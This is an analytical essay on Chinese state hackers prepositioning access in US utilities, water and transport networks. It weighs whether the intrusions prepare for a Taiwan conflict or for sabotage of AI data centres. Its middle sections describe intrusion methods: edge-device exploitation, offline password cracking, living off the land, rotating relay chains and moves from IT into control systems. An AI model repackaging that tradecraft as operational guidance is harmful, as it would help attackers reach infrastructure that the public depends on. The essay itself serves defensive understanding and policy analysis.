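# Cyber Prepositioning in Critical Infrastructure and the Sabotage of AI Projects

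## Access, attack and intent: the terms of the problem

Cyber prepositioning means gaining and keeping access to a computer network in order to disrupt it later. US agencies have accused Chinese state hackers of doing this inside American power, water, transport and telecom networks, and they believe the hackers are preparing for a conflict over Taiwan. Sabotaging a rival's AI projects is a second possible motive, which entered the strategic debate in 2025 with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal that states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening such sabotage. Large AI projects need a lot of electricity, so a state with either motive might break into the same power company.

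Suppose an electric utility on the US West Coast supplies a naval base and a campus where a company trains large AI models. A security engineer at the utility notices that an administrator's account logged in through a home router in another state while the administrator was asleep. In older logs, she sees that the same account copied the employee password database once last spring and once the year before. She finds no virus, no customer records are missing, and every breaker works.

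Her finding has at least three possible explanations. The intruder may be spying, since a utility's files show the layout of the local grid and how much power the base draws. The intrusion may be war preparation, in which a state gains access in advance for use in an armed conflict, here one over Taiwan. Or it may be groundwork for AI-project sabotage, the deliberate disruption of a rival's AI development, either directly or through the power, water and networks it needs. The campus holds an AI cluster, which is a large group of AI chips that run as one system to train or serve models, together with their buildings, power and cooling. The definition includes power and cooling because a saboteur can stop the chips by cutting off either one.

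The case is invented, but hackers have broken into real utilities. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a three-year operation by Volt Typhoon, the Chinese state hacking group at the centre of the US warnings. According to DiMolfetta's sources, the operation affected utilities and Energy Department facilities.

### Access and effect

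Access is the ability to act inside a network. An effect is the disruption or damage that someone causes with that access. The intruder in the utility has access but has so far caused no effect.

*Technical and Operational Considerations in Cyberattack and Cyberexploitation*, by a committee of the US National Academies, divides a successful cyberattack into a vulnerability, access to it, and a payload. It compares the target to a filing cabinet. The vulnerability is a lock that is easy to pick. Access is a way to reach the cabinet, which is easier to find if the cabinet is in a Washington office than if it is aboard the International Space Station. The payload is what the burglar does once the cabinet is open, such as destroying or altering the papers.

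According to the committee, spying and attack both require a vulnerability and access, and differ only in the payload. The cyber-policy scholar Herbert Lin describes such spying, which specialists call cyberexploitation, as clandestine work that takes information with the smallest intervention that will do the job. An attack makes the victim's systems unavailable or untrustworthy. These definitions give the utility's engineer little help, because the payload comes last and she has seen only the steps before it. A stolen password database, for example, is as useful to a spy as to a saboteur.

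The committee also distinguished direct effects, which fall on the computer under attack, from indirect effects, which fall on whatever that computer controls and the people who rely on it. It judged the indirect effects almost always more consequential and often the main purpose of an attack. If someone wiped the utility's control computers, the direct effect would be ruined software. The indirect effect might be a power outage at the naval base, a halted training run, or both, along with an outage at a hospital on the same line. Attackers often cannot predict how such effects will cascade, so an intruder who wanted to cut power only to the AI campus might accidentally cut it to the base as well, and the Navy would have to decide how to interpret the outage.

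### Why the break-in comes long before the attack

Attackers usually have to gain access well before they want to cause an effect. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of escalation risks between the United States and China, explains this by comparing cyber operations with weapons such as missiles, which a state can design, build and test at home. Much of the work on a cyberattack has to happen inside the adversary's network, and the result often works only on that network. Stuxnet, the code that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, drew on months if not years of reconnaissance, and nobody could have used it against North Korean centrifuges. A review of the 2015 blackout in Ukraine rated the attackers' long reconnaissance above their tools and expertise.

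A denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic, does not require early access to the target. Iranian hackers mounted a series of these attacks against US banks in 2012, with little effect. Attacks that do serious damage to a chosen target do require early access. A state that wants the option of cutting power to a particular port during a crisis has to begin in peacetime, because work that starts during the crisis will almost certainly finish too late.

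Access can also lapse. The National Academies committee gave the example of a submarine whose office network might connect to the internet in port and lose that connection at sea. More ordinary causes are a software fix that closes the vulnerability or an employee who changes a password. Prepositioning therefore includes going back to check that the access still works. US agencies saw signs that the Volt Typhoon group had kept some footholds for at least five years, according to *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a joint advisory led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

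The US military calls this kind of work operational preparation of the environment. A 2010 Pentagon definition covers mapping a system's weaknesses and securing future access to it for "anticipated hostilities", and classes both as "non-intelligence" activity. That classification depends on the intruder's purpose, but the network's owner would see much the same mapping and access if the intruder had come to collect intelligence.

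### From office computers to breakers and pumps

Information technology (IT) is a utility's office computing, such as email, billing, staff accounts and maintenance records. Operational technology (OT) controls physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and valves. NIST, the US standards agency, defines OT broadly enough to include building automation, so the systems that cool an AI cluster and distribute its power are also OT.

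Intruders tend to enter through IT because it faces the internet, and they cross into OT because most physical effects require access to it. They can often cross because engineers need to reach plant controls from their desks, and an intruder with an engineer's password can use the same route. The CISA advisory states with high confidence that Volt Typhoon placed itself on IT networks so that it could move to OT and disrupt it. The possible disruptions it describes include interference with server-room cooling and with energy and water controls. These server rooms belong to infrastructure operators rather than AI companies, though data centres depend on similar equipment.

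An intruder can disrupt some operations without crossing from IT to OT. A port with false entries in its cargo database will load ships slowly even if every crane works. A foothold in IT also does not prove that the intruder can reach OT, since the operator may have separated the two networks properly, or the stolen passwords may not work on the OT side. The engineer at the utility would want to find out early whether the intruder can reach OT, because an intruder who can open breakers poses a very different danger from one confined to the billing system, whatever either of them intends.

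### Living off the land

The engineer found no virus, which is typical of living off the land, where an intruder works inside a network using the network's own legitimate tools and accounts. The NSA's *Combatting Cyber Threat Actors Perpetrating Living Off the Land Intrusions* (2024) contrasts this method with the older practice of introducing malicious code. For example, administrators routinely run PowerShell, a Windows command tool, and an intruder who has logged in as an administrator can run it too.

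CISA's *Identifying and Mitigating Living Off the Land* (2024) gives several reasons why defenders miss this activity. The tools carry valid digital signatures, so security software may treat them as safe. Default logs often omit the details that would distinguish an intruder's commands from an administrator's, and the few hostile commands are mixed in with a very large number of innocent ones. CISA's red teams, who break into networks to test them, often use these methods, and defenders rarely detect them. Investigations in large organisations may take several months, during which intruders can extend their access and a political crisis could end.

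Living off the land also leaves less evidence of purpose. Custom malware can reveal what its makers wanted. Stuxnet's code, for example, manipulated centrifuges in very specific ways. With an administrator's account that has broad enough rights, an intruder can read a file or shut down a controller, and the account doesn't show which they intend to do.

### Taiwan and the road to the Pacific

Taiwan is a self-governing island of about 23 million people. The Chinese government claims it as part of China and has never renounced the use of force to take it. The United States has no treaty obligation to defend Taiwan, but it sells the island arms and has long left open whether American forces would fight for it. A Chinese invasion or blockade could therefore lead to war between China and the United States, and *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* includes Taiwan among the disputes that could plausibly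 spill over into armed conflict.

American forces would rely on civilian infrastructure to reach such a war. Every deployment begins on commercial railways, passes through civilian ports and airports and depends on privately owned communications, as an article in The Cipher Brief (2026) points out. USTRANSCOM, the command that moves US forces, counts commercial partners as part of the network it leads. The forces often use civilian electricity, fuel and water too, and the Defense Science Board's *Department of Defense Dependencies on Critical Infrastructure* (2024) makes separate recommendations for each. The Cipher Brief article adds that China could gain from an attack on these systems just by delaying American forces, without destroying their combat power. A few days' delay could matter a good deal if Beijing hoped to win quickly.

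The military's dependence on civilian infrastructure is hardly in dispute. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Civilian Cyber Vulnerabilities Threaten Pacific Deployment Plans* covers a similar warning from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a non-profit successor to a congressionally created commission, and the U.S. Army's *The End of Strategic Sanctuary* urges planners to assume disruption at ports, airports and rail chokepoints. It is much less certain how long a cyberattack could delay a deployment, and most of these warnings come from people arguing for more spending on protection. For the utility in the example, the dependence is enough to make the naval base a plausible target, but it doesn't rule out the campus.

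### Who did it, what it can do and what it is for

Discussions of an intrusion like this one easily run together three questions that call for different evidence.

The first question is who did it. Hackers often work through a relay network, a chain of hijacked routers and other devices that hides where an intrusion comes from, and the home router in the engineer's logs is probably just the last link. The National Academies committee considered the origin of a cyberattack much easier to conceal than that of a physical one, and noted that a third party could exploit this to start a fight between two others. Investigators try to identify the attacker by comparing methods and infrastructure across many victims, which a utility can seldom do alone.

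Engineers can test much of what the access allows an intruder to do. They can find out whether the stolen account reaches the breaker controls, and whether those breakers are on a line that feeds only the base, on a line that feeds only the campus, or at a substation upstream of both. The result holds only for the day of the test, because one more stolen password could widen the intruder's access.

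The purpose of the access depends on the plans of people in another country. The network holds only indirect traces of those plans, which can change without leaving new traces. This uncertainty underlies what the political scientist Ben Buchanan calls the "cybersecurity dilemma", in which an intrusion made for defence or spying can look to its victim like preparation for attack.

Answering one of these questions may leave the others open. If investigators proved that the intruder worked for the Chinese state, they still might not know the target, because Beijing could have reasons to cut power to both the base and the campus. If engineers proved that the intruder could open the breakers at the shared substation, they would know that both customers were at risk, but not which one the intruder was targeting, if either.

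### One foothold, several purposes

More than one of the three explanations for the break-in can be true. McLaughlin (2026), in *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers*, reports that US officials consider the networks Volt Typhoon targets good places to gather intelligence and also good places from which to shut off power or cut access to ports. Bamber and Shelley (2026), in *Major Cyber Incident*, call the group's work a long-running espionage campaign and also report the assessment that it was prepositioning for a conflict over Taiwan.

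The purpose of an intrusion can also change. An operation that starts with general intelligence collection can shift to collecting what an attack would need without the victim being able to detect the change. There is some evidence that the operation behind the first Ukrainian blackout began as espionage and became an attack only later. The age of a foothold is therefore a weak guide to its present use. An intruder who entered the utility in 2021 could hardly have been targeting an AI campus that nobody had yet planned, but the government that still holds the access in 2026 can locate the campus and consider it as a target.

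The same access can serve both war preparation and AI-project sabotage, so an analyst who gives war preparation a probability of 80% need not limit sabotage to 20%. She might, for example, give sabotage 30%, and give 25% to the possibility that the access serves both purposes. The probability of at least one is then 80 + 30 − 25, or 85%. Evidence for one purpose also need not count against the other. A discovery that the intruder had studied the base's power supply would raise the estimate for war preparation but might leave the estimate for sabotage unchanged.

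The people who hold the access may also be undecided about its purpose. A foothold that took years to build is worth keeping as an option, and its owners can wait until a crisis to decide whether to spy, threaten or attack. In that case, the utility's engineer cannot learn their intention from even the best logs, because they have not yet settled on one.

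## How Chinese intruders entered and stayed in US infrastructure

The break-in at the invented utility is modelled on the methods of Volt Typhoon, a group that US agencies described publicly in May 2023. In February 2024 CISA, the NSA, the FBI and allied agencies published a much longer account of those methods, based largely on what US investigators found while helping victims. The agencies confirmed that the group had compromised the IT networks of multiple organisations, mostly in communications, energy, transport and water. The victims were on the US mainland and elsewhere, including Guam, a Pacific island territory with large American bases. Some were small organisations with weak security that provided essential services to larger organisations or important places.

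The agencies confirmed these compromises, whereas the group's aim of disrupting OT was their assessment.

### Reconnaissance and entry

Before Volt Typhoon's operators enter an organisation's network, they research its layout, its security measures, its users' habits and the names of key IT staff. They find some of this on the victim's website and some through search engines that index internet-connected devices. The research also helps them hide later. In some intrusions they may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours, because a login at an odd hour can set off an alert. The intruder at the invented utility did not take this precaution and logged in while the administrator was asleep.

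The operators usually enter through an edge device, such as a router, a firewall or the VPN gateway that lets employees connect from home. Outsiders can reach these devices because they sit between an organisation's network and the internet. CISA lists products from Fortinet, Ivanti, Netgear, Citrix and Cisco among those the group has exploited. The operators often use a known flaw that the owner hasn't fixed. They also find and use zero-days, which are flaws the manufacturer doesn't yet have a fix for.

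In one confirmed case, Chinese intruders probably entered through an unpatched Fortinet firewall. An unpatched Fortinet device also stored the login for a domain administrator account, which controls an entire office network, so the intruders who broke into the device gained that control almost immediately. After the first entry, intruders tend to return through the victim's own VPN, as a remote employee would.

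### From one account to every password

On a Windows network, a server called the domain controller checks passwords against a database that holds each user's name, groups and scrambled password. Volt Typhoon's operators typically log in to this server with a stolen administrator account, copy the database with Windows' own tools and take the copy away. They can then guess passwords on their own machines, scrambling each guess the same way and looking for a match. The victim sees no failed logins because the guessing happens outside its network.

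The group does this so regularly that CISA tells victims to assume the intruders have compromised the whole domain.

The operators also target individual administrators. At one victim, they sought an administrator's web browsing history, then returned about four months later for the same person's saved browser logins and the key that decrypts them. The agencies also saw the group target the personal email accounts of network staff.

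The operators move between machines mostly through Remote Desktop, the standard Windows feature for operating one computer from another. Besides built-in tools, they have used Mimikatz, a well-known password-stealing tool, and at one victim they installed a tunnelling program on two servers to open a hidden channel out of the network. A defender who finds malware therefore can't rule the group out. The operators also delete selected logs.

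### The approach to the controls

At a water utility the agencies did not name, investigators could trace the operators' activity over nine months. The operators entered through a VPN with an administrator's credentials and moved to a file server, the domain controller and two management servers. One management server ran the organisation's virtual machines and was adjacent to its OT. There, the operators listed the saved sessions in PuTTY, a program engineers use to connect to remote equipment. These included connections to water treatment plants, wells, an electrical substation and network security devices.

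CISA and its partners concluded that the group potentially had access to all of these, but a list of saved connections does not prove that anyone opened one. The evidence was stronger at other victims, where the group's operators tried manufacturers' default passwords on OT equipment and, in certain cases, had stolen passwords that would have let them into OT systems. In one confirmed compromise, they moved into a control system and were in a position to reach a second. The agencies do not describe them opening a breaker or changing a pump's settings in any of these cases.

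The operators also took diagrams and manuals from one file server. These covered switchgear, the systems that monitor and control equipment remotely, and relays, which trip a breaker when they detect a fault. The operators browsed folders of construction drawings at another victim.

This seems to conflict with industry reports, endorsed by the agencies, that the group explores networks but does not steal data. The two accounts are consistent if "data" means the business and personal records that thieves and spies usually want. The group mostly took passwords and engineering documents, which are useful for getting back in or operating the equipment. The fact that no customer records are missing should therefore give the engineer at the invented utility little reassurance.

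### Years of quiet

Once the operators have working accounts, they do very little except renew them. They probably copied one victim's password database from three domain controllers over four years. They copied another victim's twice in nine months.

CISA reported that the intruders had kept access to some victims' IT networks for at least five years, which would date those footholds to early 2019 or before. The agencies didn't claim five years of access to breakers or pumps. The figure also doesn't describe the whole campaign, though people often repeat it as if it did.

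Removing such an intruder is disruptive for a utility. The agencies advise a victim to disconnect its office network from the internet if it can do so without disrupting critical functions. They then advise it to reset the passwords on affected accounts, check the settings of its edge devices, and reconnect only when its leaders trust the result. Even then, the utility may never learn when the intruder arrived. Windows keeps some application logs longer than its security logs, so investigators may have to date the break-in from indirect evidence in the application logs, such as a record that someone mounted a copy of the password database.

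### The utility in Littleton, Massachusetts

Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments is a public utility that serves the towns of Littleton and Boxborough. According to RTO Insider's *Dragos Outlines Voltzite Electric Utility Breach* (2025), the break-in there was the first known attack by Voltzite on a US electric utility. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, uses the name Voltzite for a group that it says overlaps with Volt Typhoon. The US agencies treat the two names as equivalent.

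When the utility learned that Voltzite had persistent access to its network, it had already chosen Dragos to monitor its OT through a government-funded programme run by the American Public Power Association. Dragos installed its sensors ahead of schedule, and its analysts then saw the group using file sharing and Remote Desktop to move between machines close to the utility's OT. The utility removed the intruders and changed the design of its network. The old design had mixed IT and OT traffic, which would have made it easier to cross from one to the other.

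Dragos writes that the group broke in to collect data on OT systems and that the compromised information included no sensitive customer data. This resembles what federal investigators found elsewhere. Dragos does not list the compromised files, claim that the group could operate the utility's equipment, or explain why the group wanted a small utility in New England.

Dragos's case study, last updated in February 2025, does not date the break-in or its discovery. MixMode, another security vendor, says in its blog post *Volt Typhoon, Salt Typhoon, APT41, This Is No Longer a Drill* that the intruders stayed at a Massachusetts utility for nearly a year, but that figure needs better support. The case study also advertises Dragos's products, but its basic facts are more credible than most vendor claims because it names the victim and quotes two of its managers.

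A February 2026 report by Dragos described Voltzite as having access inside the control loop, the cycle in which sensors report to a controller and the controller adjusts the equipment. It also described a separate group that breaks into networks and hands over the access. If that is right, traces at the point of entry may identify a different group from the one that now holds the access. Both findings are one company's assessments and should carry less weight than the compromises the government has confirmed.

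### The KV botnet

In December 2023, the American telecom company Lumen (2023) exposed the KV botnet, one of the relay networks that had hidden Volt Typhoon's connections. Since early 2022, the botnet's operators had run it on hijacked routers and firewalls in homes and small offices, which corporate security teams don't monitor. According to CISA, Volt Typhoon had recently relied on Cisco and Netgear routers that their manufacturers no longer supported.

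Lumen blocked the botnet's traffic on its own network and announced that this had stopped further attacks on critical infrastructure. The FBI disrupted the botnet the same month and announced its operation in January 2024. Lumen's announcement was too optimistic. According to The Executive Brief's *Volt Typhoon botnet rebounds with 1,500 routers*, a summary of later Lumen research, only the part of the botnet that carried the hackers' data largely stopped working. A sister network called JDY, which the hackers used to scan for targets, survived and has grown to more than 1,500 devices.

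A connection through the KV botnet was also not conclusive evidence of Volt Typhoon's involvement. Other groups linked to Beijing used the botnet too, according to Clubic's *Pendant trois ans, des pirates chinois ont utilisé des routeurs piratés*, a French press account.

### Silent Train

Volt Typhoon had started on a replacement before the FBI's takedown. Black Lotus Labs, Lumen's research unit, disclosed it on 28 October 2026 in *Silent Train*, after tracking it for about three years. The researchers date its start to around November 2023, and its use increased after the takedown.

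The KV botnet was a standing network, so defenders who learned its addresses could block them. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* describes how Silent Train's operators built a new chain of relays for each session. A session started from a rented server outside the United States, passed through hijacked devices in other countries and exited through one or more hijacked devices in the United States, so the victim saw a connection from an American address. Up to six steps separated the operator from the victim. In the early chains, the operators used a home or office device for one session and then restored it to its original state.

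Michael Horka, who led the research, said that the group could rebuild a chain in less than two minutes and that sessions lasted roughly four hours on average, according to an interview relayed in The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026). If a victim reported a suspicious address the next morning, the hackers would probably have already cleaned the router at that address and left it.

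The researchers counted more than 27 classes of device in the network, from home routers made by TP-Link and Netgear to business firewalls and monitoring servers. The individual devices changed constantly, but each model kept the same role. According to Clubic, modems from the Brazilian maker Intelbras served only as relays, while Netgear Orbi routers and FortiGate firewalls served as the American exit points. From early 2025, the operators kept some business equipment in service for one to three months. Horka told McLaughlin that his team had followed many leads before it found a network pattern it could recognise again.

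Volt Typhoon reserved Silent Train for its most sensitive work, such as exploiting flaws, stealing credentials and removing data, and used other infrastructure for reconnaissance. A typical session targeted one to five victims, often only one.

The disclosure also showed a change in where the group enters. Many of the intrusions began in management platforms, the software from which administrators control large numbers of computers or network devices at once. Black Lotus Labs tied the network to four confirmed zero-day campaigns:

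| Product | What administrators use it for |
|---|---|
| Versa Director | Running the networks that connect an organisation's sites |
| N-able N-central | Managing customers' computers remotely |
| Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN | Running the networks that connect an organisation's sites |
| VeloCloud Orchestrator | Running the networks that connect an organisation's sites |

It suspects a fifth, against Quest KACE, which manages an organisation's computers.

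An intruder who starts in a management platform can skip much of the slow work that investigators saw at the water utility. He doesn't need to find the administrators and move from server to server, because the platform already has authority over the machines he wants, though he may still have to cross into OT. He also leaves less evidence. Investigators working with Black Lotus Labs found that the intruders had erased or altered logs and used remote-control code that existed only in memory.

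On the same day, Cisco's research team, Talos, reported that a group it tracks as UAT-11473 had exploited the Cisco flaw and installed KeyDrift. This custom malware keeps access to the network controllers and steals the keys that protect traffic between sites. Talos found considerable overlap between the group's infrastructure and Silent Train. If UAT-11473 is Volt Typhoon, then Volt Typhoon now sometimes uses purpose-built malware, rather than living almost entirely off the land as earlier accounts described. But shared relays are limited evidence that two groups are the same, as the KV botnet showed.

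Silent Train's victims included government bodies, telecom and satellite companies, defence contractors, IT firms and universities with military ties. They also included organisations in water, energy, transport, aviation and emergency services. The group targeted Hawaii, California and Texas most often. Black Lotus Labs considers this consistent with preparation for a crisis in the Indo-Pacific, though Texas also has some of the country's largest AI data centres.

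Press accounts differ on the number of victims. Black Lotus Labs writes that its tracking helped Lumen alert hundreds of affected customers over three years. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, reports that the group infiltrated hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. That claim goes further than Lumen's alerts, because the victims included universities and IT firms, and an alert based on network traffic doesn't establish how far an intruder got. Horka warned that the findings "should not be interpreted as a complete census of Volt Typhoon activity."

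### Contractors and shared tools

Some of the tools behind Chinese intrusions come from private companies. The best documented of these companies is Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing security firm with government contracts. It ran a botnet known as Raptor Train. The Australian Signals Directorate counted more than 200,000 infected devices worldwide in 2024, and US authorities took the botnet down that September. According to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*, the FBI also held the company responsible for intrusions that the security industry attributes to a group called Flax Typhoon, whose known targets include government agencies, universities and manufacturers in Taiwan.

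The company kept working after the takedown and after the US Treasury imposed sanctions in January 2025. On 8 October 2026 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had seized seven internet domains used by two more of the company's tools, Microscan and FishHub. Microscan searches networks for weaknesses. FishHub breaks into networks with deceptive emails and was still running in March 2026.

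In 2022, hackers used Microscan to scan a power company in South Carolina and gas and power companies in Taiwan, according to Help Net Security's *FBI disrupts Flax Typhoon hacking tools used in global cyberattacks* (2026). A scan checks a network for possible ways in. The hackers broke into two Taiwanese universities soon after scanning them, but Zhang (2026) points out in *US Seizes 7 Domains Used by China-Linked Hackers to Target Critical Infrastructure* that the court filings don't establish that anyone breached the South Carolina company.

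Officials described the purpose of this activity in different ways on the same occasion. The joint advisory, the FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), is about the theft of sensitive data, much of it email. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, warned that actors affiliated with Beijing were embedding themselves in infrastructure, including operational technology, to disrupt it "at a future time of their choosing," according to ExecutiveGov. He was probably speaking of Chinese hacking in general, since the advisory's summary concerns stolen data. Citing the Integrity Tech case as evidence of planned sabotage means relying more on his comment than on the published findings.

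Integrity Tech is not the only such supplier. In August 2026, the FBI's *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) exposed another set of hacking platforms. According to The Record's *QScan and QTRouter takedown*, the victims included power companies, telecom providers and hospitals, and an FBI official said a company in Nanjing sells stolen data and hacking services to China's military and intelligence agencies. An intrusion is harder to attribute when the supplier has several customers. If the engineer at the invented utility matched her intruder's tools to such a company, she would know who had made them but not which customer had used them.

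### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is an industry name for Chinese state hackers known mainly for spying through telecom networks. CISA (2025), the NSA, the FBI and foreign partners issued an advisory in August 2025 on activity that partly overlaps with the group's. According to the advisory's title, the compromised networks feed a global espionage system. NSA (2025) listed telecommunications, government, transport, lodging and military networks among the targets and linked the activity to several Chinese companies.

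Salt Typhoon's methods overlap with Volt Typhoon's more than the official descriptions might suggest. Both groups exploit weaknesses in victims' systems to get in, and both keep long-term access. Salt Typhoon had needed no zero-days by the time the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published their advisory, which reported that the group had considerable success with flaws that were already public.

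Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon differ mainly in what each group has done with its access. The agencies found Volt Typhoon's choice of targets and behaviour inconsistent with ordinary spying, while they presented the Salt Typhoon activity as espionage. But an intruder with administrator rights on a telecom company's router can usually redirect traffic or shut the router down, as well as copy traffic, so China could also use access it gained for listening to phone calls to cut them off. This inference rests on how routers work. The agencies' warnings about Salt Typhoon concern spying rather than outages.

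### How many footholds remain

No public source gives a reliable count of the networks that Volt Typhoon can still enter. The agencies never published how many victims they confirmed in 2024. Lumen's figure covers only alerts to its customers, and it includes organisations that may have since removed the intruders.

Official and press accounts of the campaign also differ. Aviatrix, a cloud-security vendor, cites a TechRadar headline in which the NSA calls Volt Typhoon "not successful" at persisting in critical infrastructure. That seems to conflict with the five years of access that the NSA itself had reported, unless the agency meant that defenders had since removed the group. The anonymous sources who told DiMolfetta of trouble at utilities and Energy Department facilities said it occurred in roughly the past year. Their claims suggest that the campaign continues but don't show how often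 it succeeds.

It is also unclear whether Silent Train still operates. Clubic refers to the network's "neutralisation", but Horka compared the disclosure to dropping a rock into a still pond to see what happens, which suggests the network was not yet out of action.

Any count would go out of date quickly. The same group might have re-entered a utility through a new flaw in 2026 after the utility reset its passwords in 2024. A count would also treat access to billing systems the same as access to substation controls.

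## Why the intrusions were read as preparation for war over Taiwan

US agencies have not published any Chinese order or war plan that mentions Volt Typhoon's access. They inferred its purpose from which organisations the hackers targeted, what they did inside the networks and what they left alone. The hackers seemed more interested in disrupting equipment than in collecting information. They disrupted nothing in peacetime, so officials concluded that they were saving the access for a crisis. Officials thought a crisis over Taiwan was the most likely to lead to fighting between China and the United States, so they inferred that the access was meant for that. The evidence that the hackers planned disruption is much stronger than the evidence linking those plans to Taiwan.

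### The case against ordinary spying

A small water or power company holds few secrets that a foreign intelligence service would want. This is one reason the agencies found the choice of targets hard to explain as espionage. The argument is weaker for some of the other victims. Microsoft, which exposed the group in May 2023, listed government, information technology, education and manufacturing among the affected sectors. The victims of Silent Train, the group's newer relay network, included defence contractors and universities with military ties. Any intelligence service would want to read their files, and even a small utility would interest a military spy if it supplied a base.

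The group's approach to OT is harder to explain as spying. CISA and its partners judged that the hackers mainly collected information, such as the documents on relays and switchgear, that would help someone cause physical effects later. At the water utility that investigators studied most closely, the agencies thought the hackers had probably moved to one management server because it was next to the OT. At some sites the hackers could also have reached the surveillance cameras. A spy might copy a wiring diagram to learn how a grid works, but would have little reason to try default passwords on the equipment, as the hackers did.

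CISA also took the hackers' long quiet periods and lack of commercial theft as a sign that they wanted to stay in the network rather than exploit it at once. This pattern is strong evidence against criminals or spies seeking trade secrets, but weaker evidence against a patient intelligence service, which would also want to stay. Because the hackers deleted logs, investigators may have missed some thefts.

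The last reason is that an intruder in the networks of civilian railways, ports and airports could slow military movement. Guam is the best example among the known targets because it matters far more to a war in the western Pacific than to industrial espionage.

Outsiders can't check how well the other victims fit this reading, because the agencies named sectors and a few places but almost no organisations. One known victim, the municipal utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, has no obvious part in a Pacific deployment. So much American infrastructure serves the military that a hacker who picked utilities and ports at random would also hit many that a deployment depends on. Showing that Volt Typhoon chose its victims for their military role would require comparing the full list of victims with the organisations it passed over, and nobody has published such a comparison.

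### How firmly officials have put it

Intelligence Community Directive 203, the standard for written analysis in US intelligence, defines "probably" as a chance of roughly 55 to 80%. High, moderate or low confidence instead describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. Microsoft does not have to follow the standard, but it also attached a level of confidence to its finding.

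The U.S. intelligence community's 2025 Annual Threat Assessment for Congress, which MeriTalk quotes, referred to Volt Typhoon by name. The newest edition (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026), published in March 2026, covers Chinese prepositioning in its cyber section and the likely effects of Chinese cyberattacks in its discussion of Taiwan.

| Assessment | Claim | Confidence or likelihood given |
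|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, May 2023 | The group is developing the ability to disrupt communications between the US and Asia in future crises | Moderate confidence |
| CISA and partners, February 2024 | The group is placing itself on IT networks so that it can reach and disrupt OT | High confidence |
| The same advisory | The disruption would come in a major crisis or conflict with the US | None stated |
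| 2025 threat assessment | China is prepositioning access for attacks in a crisis or conflict | None stated |
| 2026 threat assessment | China continues prepositioning to advance its ability to attack the US | None stated |
| The same assessment | If the US intervened over Taiwan, Chinese cyberattacks would disrupt its transport | "Probably" |

In February 2024, the agencies gave no confidence level for their claim about a crisis or conflict, though people often quote their "high confidence" in a separate judgement as if it covered the whole interpretation of the intrusions as preparation for war. The agencies did not mention Taiwan in stating either judgement.

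Even more cautiously, Microsoft wrote in the same post that the observed behaviour suggested the group intended to carry out espionage and keep its access for as long as possible. When Bajak (2023) reported the finding for the Associated Press in *China-backed hacker group called 'Volt Typhoon'*, Fortune described the group in its headline as "working to cripple American infrastructure", which went well beyond what Microsoft had written. New evidence probably contributed a lot to the move from moderate to high confidence nine months later, since US agencies had by then worked inside the networks of several victims.

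In the 2024 advisory, Canada's cyber centre judged that the direct threat to Canadian infrastructure was probably lower than the threat to American infrastructure, while Australia and New Zealand wrote only that theirs could be vulnerable to similar activity. One would expect a country preparing for a war over Taiwan to target mainly the United States, because American forces would matter most in that war. But the United States also has many of the world's largest AI projects, so the same focus would also fit a plan to sabotage them.

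The 2026 assessment made the link to Taiwan more explicit but described the campaign more vaguely. Its cyber section describes both China and Russia as continuing their "pre-positioning efforts" and does not name Volt Typhoon. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, was even less specific when she presented the assessment to the Senate in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026). She said that China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups break into infrastructure and other networks to collect intelligence, make money and "create options for future disruption", but she did not say which motive applied to which actor.

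*ODNI to CISOs on threat assessments* (2026), a CSO Online opinion piece for corporate security chiefs, complained that the government had stopped tracking named campaigns in public and warned that the silence did not mean anyone had removed the intruders. The warning is fair, but the piece overstates the silence, because the 2026 intelligence assessment still mentions prepositioning. *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (Montgomery and Yang, 2026) praised the assessment's cyber analysis overall but criticised its hedging on specific operations already under way and on the most likely course of a Taiwan crisis.

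### Delay, panic and deterrence

The US intelligence community warned in its 2024 threat assessment that if Beijing believed a major conflict with the United States was imminent, it would consider "aggressive cyber operations" against American infrastructure and military assets. The intelligence community thought such a strike would aim to deter US military action by impeding decisions in Washington, causing panic and interfering with deployments. In January 2024, Jen Easterly, then the director of CISA, told a House committee that outages in pipelines, telecoms, water and transport would cause "societal panic and chaos" and weaken America's ability and will to fight.

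These statements combine aims that call for different attacks. To delay a deployment, China would need to disrupt particular ports, rail lines and fuel depots when American forces began to move, and the public might barely notice. To cause panic, it would need outages that millions of people noticed, and a large city with no military importance might be a better target than a naval port. Panic is also an unreliable aim, because Americans who lost power and water to a Chinese attack might demand either that their government stay out of the war or that it fight.

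Deterrence differs from both because it has to influence a decision that Washington has not yet made. China would be threatening harm if American forces intervened and implicitly offering to spare the country if they did not. Once China had cut the power, the attack could deter only as a warning of further attacks. Deterrence also requires the American government to know, or at least suspect, that the access exists.

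Secret access is therefore useful for wartime disruption, but it cannot deter anyone who doesn't know about it. Revealing the access risks losing it, because a warned utility can reset its passwords and rebuild its network. Volt Typhoon took great care to stay hidden, which fits a plan to use the access in war better than a plan to threaten with it in peacetime. A state could keep the access secret until a crisis began and then reveal it, but defenders would start searching for the intruders just when the state most needed the access.

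China could soften this trade-off by letting Washington know that it had access to many networks without saying which ones, or by causing one small outage as a demonstration and keeping its other footholds in reserve. The United States also revealed some of the access itself when it publicised Volt Typhoon in 2023 and 2024. This may have given China some deterrence that it had not sought, since American leaders had to assume that investigators had missed some of the footholds. But Beijing denied that the group was Chinese, and a threat works poorly if the country behind it will neither acknowledge it nor explain what would lead it to act.

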